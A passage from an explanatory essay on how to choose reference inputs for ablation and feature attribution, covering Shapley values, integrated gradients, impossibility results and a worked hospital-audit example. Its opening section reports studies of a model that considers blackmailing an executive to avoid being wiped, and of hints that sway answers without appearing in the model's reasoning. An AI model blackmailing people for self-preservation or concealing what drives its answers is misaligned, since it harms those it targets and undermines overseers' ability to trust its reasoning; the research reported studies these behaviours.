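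A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences could have concluded that the written reasoning hardly affects what the model does. Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the sentence fits. In one chain of thought, the model continued with its plan after the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this". In another, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to consider writing to the board instead. But the second sentence also makes a more specific objection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using text the model would naturally write.

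Resampling's advantage was also less clear in the sentences immediately after an insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones. Many of the changes after handwritten sentences must therefore have left the final action unchanged. On mathematical problems, handwritten sentences changed the next steps more often than resampled ones (64.7% against 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

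For self-preservation, the type of insertion made no difference. Adding statements about survival barely changed the blackmail rate, whether they were resampled or not.

### Stated and unstated motives

Removing a stated motive from the model's reasoning does not test for an unstated one. Every continuation in the blackmail experiment began with the same emails about the wipe, and the model's weights never changed. If the threat of shutdown influences the model without appearing in its reasoning, it does so in both the actual case and the reference case, and the comparison cancels it out. Macar and colleagues therefore call their result a null finding, not definitive evidence about self-preservation.

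Another of their experiments shows that information a model never mentions can strongly influence its answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they found a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small steps, so deleting any one sentence would have revealed little of its influence.

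To test for an unstated wish to survive, an experimenter has to change the prompt instead of the reasoning, for example by removing the planned wipe but leaving the affair in the emails. If blackmail became rarer, the threat of shutdown would be part of its cause. But in the emails, Alex's replacement will also follow a different company strategy, so the blackmail might be an attempt to protect the old strategy. To separate that motive from a wish to survive, the experimenter would need another version of the prompt in which the wipe goes ahead but the strategy stays the same.

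## Can any criterion single out the right reference?

Experiments cannot easily settle which reference is right, because ablations, deletion scores and retraining tests all need a reference too. An argument from general principles would avoid this circularity, and the obvious place to look for such an argument is the axioms behind Shapley values and integrated gradients.

### What the axioms leave open

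People often justify Shapley values with the theorem that only one way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the theorem starts from a table with a value for every set of players. In a real game, each set of players produces a result, but a model produces a result for a set of features only after someone decides what values the missing features take. Each decision gives a different table, and the theorem gives a unique answer for each table. The uniqueness proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also takes as given a function that fills in the absent features.

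The axioms can rule out some references. The *dummy* axiom requires that a feature the model never uses get zero credit. Conditional sampling can violate this axiom when features are correlated, as in the copied-feature example. But supporters of conditional sampling want correlated features to share credit, so they can reject the axiom and keep the method.

Fixing a single baseline still leaves a choice of method. When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that one set of further axioms singles out Shapley values with that baseline, while another singles out integrated gradients. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with the input $(5, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, Shapley values give credits of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. Both proofs work for any baseline, so neither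 gives a reason to choose zeros over an average patient or a healthy scan.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions can be no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. So even if we stop looking for a uniquely correct baseline, we can't assume that attributions reliably reveal how a model behaves.

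Two models with one feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and let

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(2x,\; 6 - 2x).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a credit of 2 in each. But a slightly higher input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Suppose a user sees the credit of 2 and predicts with probability $p$ that the output will rise. The prediction is right for $f$ with probability $p$ and right for $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities sum to 1 for any $p$, so averaged over the two models, the user does no better than by tossing a coin.

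"Random guessing" therefore describes the worst case over a class of models. The theorem doesn't imply that attributions are right half the time on the networks people train. If the outputs of those networks rarely change direction between the baseline and the input, a positive credit may be a good guide to what a small increase would do, but the user needs separate evidence that they rarely do. The axioms are also compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as showing that they contradict one another, but the theorem limits what anyone can infer from the resulting attributions.

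A closer baseline of 1.9 gives the correct signs in this example, with credit of 0.1 for $f$ and −0.2 for $g$. That baseline would still fail for a third model that turns at 1.95. How close the baseline must be depends on the model's shape, which the user doesn't know in advance.

A user can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to ask a very local question, such as which way the output moves for an arbitrarily small change, and use the gradient to answer it. The other is to test the behaviour directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Direct testing also uses a reference, but the user's question determines it. For example, someone who asks what an extra £1,000 of income would do has already specified the alternative input.

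In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a related result by asking how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both it and the prediction form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general. Since gradients need no baseline, avoiding a baseline does not by itself make an explanation informative. Both methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees are shallow or that its slopes and curvature are small. A developer can also make explanations informative by attesting that they hold across a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues doubt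 that, without such assurances, current explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

### Matching the question

Since the mathematics does not determine the reference, a researcher has to justify the choice on other grounds, most naturally that it fits the question. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then receives no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. The same baseline would be useless to a regulator investigating age discrimination, because it rules out any credit for age.

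Many questions are too vague to determine a reference. "Did this feature matter?" could mean that the output would have changed without it, or that the feature was enough to secure the output. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a model of three yes-or-no features that approves an applicant if

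$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5.$$

Suppose all three features equal 1. A necessity test replaces only the feature in question. Changing $x_1$ alone reverses the decision, so $x_1$ is necessary, while changing either of the others alone has no effect. A sufficiency test keeps the feature and varies all the others. With $x_1$ kept at 1, the decision is still approval in three of the four combinations of the other two features, so $x_1$ is not quite sufficient.

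Whether a reference fits the question is also a matter of judgement, because no measurement shows that it matches what someone meant to ask. A researcher who gets an unwelcome result can always say it answered a different question. Stating the question before running the experiment limits this.

### Removing the information or keeping the input realistic

The reference must also remove the information under study. Removing one feature or component may not be enough, because others often carry the same information. A researcher can check by training a classifier to recover the information from what the model still receives. If the classifier succeeds, some of the information remains, but failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better classifier might recover it.

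Removing information conflicts with keeping the model in its normal range whenever features are correlated. Let $x_S$ be the features that the analyst keeps and $r$ the replacement for the rest. For the combined input to be realistic, the pair $(x_S, r)$ must have the same distribution as real data. For $r$ to carry no information about $x_S$, the two must be independent. Both conditions can hold only if

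$$p(x_S, x_{\bar S}) = p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S}),$$

which means that the features were independent to begin with. Otherwise the analyst has to accept either some impossible inputs or some leakage. In the extreme case of a copied feature, a realistic replacement restores the original exactly and removes nothing.

Realistic replacements can also make explanations less stable. Lin and colleagues consider a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in its input. With fixed or marginal replacements, the same limit holds for the output on partial inputs. With conditional replacements, the limit they derive rises to $L + 2BM$, where $B$ bounds the size of the model's outputs and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the kept ones change. $M$ can be large when one feature is almost a combination of others, so two nearly identical applicants may receive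 quite different explanations.

One response is to attribute the output to groups of correlated features instead of to single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this, and proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated. Replacing a whole group at once avoids impossible combinations within it, but cannot show which feature in the group mattered.

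A realistic state does not prove that the model is working normally, as Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed. Checking for realism is most useful as a warning, because a wildly abnormal state is a reason to distrust a result about normal operation.

### The least damage

Li and Janson's proof picks out the constant that does the least average damage among replacements that don't depend on the prompt. This reference has a considerable advantage because a computer can search for it and other researchers can check the result. However, the constant depends on the chosen prompts and measure of damage, so much of the argument about the reference shifts to which prompts to include.

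The least damaging replacement can also poorly predict what will happen when an engineer deletes a component from a model. Zero ablation predicts this correctly, even if most of the damage is spoofing, because the deletion will do the same damage to the deployed model.

### A control of equal size

Any large enough disturbance will harm a network, whatever information it removes. Paraphrase controls address this problem for prompt edits. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied a similar control to ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that use both attention blocks and Mamba blocks to share information across an image.

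Let $x$ be a block's output and $\bar x$ its average over a set of reference images. Mean ablation adds the change $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the output. The control instead adds $\Pi\Delta$, the entries of $\Delta$ in shuffled order. This change has the same size and location but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia ran both on 50,000 images and averaged the control over ten shuffles. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the smallest model lost.

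| Blocks disturbed | Mean ablation | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| L2B4, an attention block | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 7.8 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Ablating L2B4 did more damage than ablating any other single block, but the control did at least as much. An ordinary analysis without the control would have called L2B4 the most important block. Kousar and Zia conclude that it sits at a fragile position in the network, and that its high rank reveals little about what it computes. Across the 12 blocks, damage from the real ablation and damage from the control had a rank correlation of 0.83. The effect of the blocks' content became visible only when the experimenters removed whole groups, where mean ablation did much more damage than the control.

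The control can detect content in single blocks when there is enough of it. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did. MambaVision differs partly because ablating a single block does so little damage. Relative to that damage, content affected accuracy about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

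The shuffled control also has a weakness, because it could cause the same amount of damage as mean ablation for a different reason. Mean ablation removes information by replacing the block's output, whereas the control adds noise to that output and may only obscure the information. The close match across many blocks makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't exclude it.

A control also doesn't remove the need to choose a reference. Kousar and Zia ran the model on larger images. When they recalculated the averages for those images, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage per block than the controls. The difference disappeared when they used averages from the original image size.

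### Predicting what an action would do

We can support the choice of a reference by showing that it correctly predicts something observable. For example, a hospital deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement can retrain its model without that measurement and compare the actual change with the change each reference predicted. This is the most demanding of the criteria because a reference can fail it.

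Conditional sampling has a special claim when the action is retraining. Suppose a model predicts the average outcome $Y$ for patients with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ as well as anything could. Averaging its output over the realistic values of $x_2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2]\,\big|\,x_1\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1],$$

which is what an equally good model trained without $x_2$ would predict. Real models are imperfect and may change in other ways when retrained, so the match is only approximate. If the action is instead to alter one entry on a form, the person's other details stay as they are, and the right forecast comes from making that alteration and running the existing model.

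The criterion doesn't help when nobody plans to act. For example, a researcher studying how a model stores facts may never delete or retrain a component, and several hypothetical actions would fit the research equally well.

### Reporting several references

The pluralist response is to use several references and claim only what holds across them. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. One method ranked triage data as most important, another ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and a third ranked demographic details highest. Someone who used only the third method might have started an investigation into discrimination that the other two would not have prompted.

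Across the three baselines in the workshop example, the credit for machines ranged from 0 to 3 and the credit for hours from 3 to 6. The pluralist conclusion is that hours mattered at least as much as machines. This is a weaker claim than any one baseline seemed to support, but it holds under all three.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly regards dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers hide the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. It also recommends that researchers check a few things before concluding that two methods conflict. The methods should explain the same output and features and use comparable references, and neither should have a large approximation error, since some apparent disagreements are only errors in calculation.

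The obvious objection is that agreement among poor references proves little. In MambaVision, mean and resample ablation ranked the blocks almost identically (correlation 0.96), but shuffled noise largely reproduced the ranking. Both kinds of ablation were sensitive to the same fragile positions. Poor references can also hide a real finding. A black baseline gives a killer whale's black skin no credit, so requiring every reference to agree would remove the skin from the explanation.

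Pluralists therefore need reasons to accept a reference, and the other criteria can supply them. Agreement between references is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses, for instance when one creates unrealistic inputs and another leaks information. It is also stronger when a control or a model with a known mechanism shows that the experiment could have come out differently. Benchmark scores are a less reliable reason to accept a reference. Martino and Tschiatschek found that a method based on blurring did best on insertion and deletion tests that also used blurring. They suggest that this overlap may have favoured the method.

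### Does this model use a patient's sex?

Suppose an auditor examines a hospital's risk model. Let $s$ be the recorded sex, 1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. Let $b$ be a blood measurement that is either high (1) or low (−1), and is high for 80% of men and 20% of women. The model's score is

$$f = 3b + s.$$

The auditor takes a man with a high measurement and a score of 4 and asks how much of that score is due to his sex.

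| Criterion | Reference | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question "What if the record said female?" | The same patient with the entry swapped | 2 |
| Remove the information in the entry | The entry of a randomly chosen patient | 1 on average |
| Keep the input realistic | The entry of a random patient with a high measurement | 0.4 on average |
| Do the least damage | The best constant, which is 0 | 1 |
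| Compare with an equal-sized control | The swap, alongside a harmless edit | 2, less the control's effect |
| Predict retraining without the entry | A model trained on $b$ alone | 0.4 |

In the least-damage row, damage means squared error, and the constant 0 doesn't correspond to any actual patient. The retraining row relies on the assumption that the original model was as accurate as possible. The control matters most if the model's input is doctors' notes. If the input is two coded entries, there may be no harmless edit to compare.

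Every reference lowers this man's score, so the auditor can safely say that the model uses the entry and that the entry raises his score. But the size of the effect varies fivefold across references. If the complaint is that the hospital would have treated a woman with the same results differently, the relevant figure is 2. If the proposal is to drop the entry and retrain, the relevant figure is 0.4, because the new model would recover part of the information from the blood measurement.

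An audit can also err in the other direction, by crediting features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The model used body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and ignored the other seven features, including sex. Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave those seven no credit, but conditional Shapley values gave them some. Sparse data made this worse. If no two patients share a value for any feature, knowing one value identifies the patient, so the first feature in each ordering receives all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result, making sex look as important as body mass index.

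None of the references in the table measures how much of the gap between men's and women's scores comes through the blood measurement. Men score 2.8 on average and women −2.8, a gap of 5.6 points, and only 2 of those points come from the recorded sex. If the hospital deleted $s$ from the formula, swapping the recorded sex would have no effect, but a gap of 3.6 points would remain. The auditor has to compare the two groups' scores to find it. Deciding whether this gap is justified requires medical evidence about whether a high measurement indicates the same risk in women as in men.
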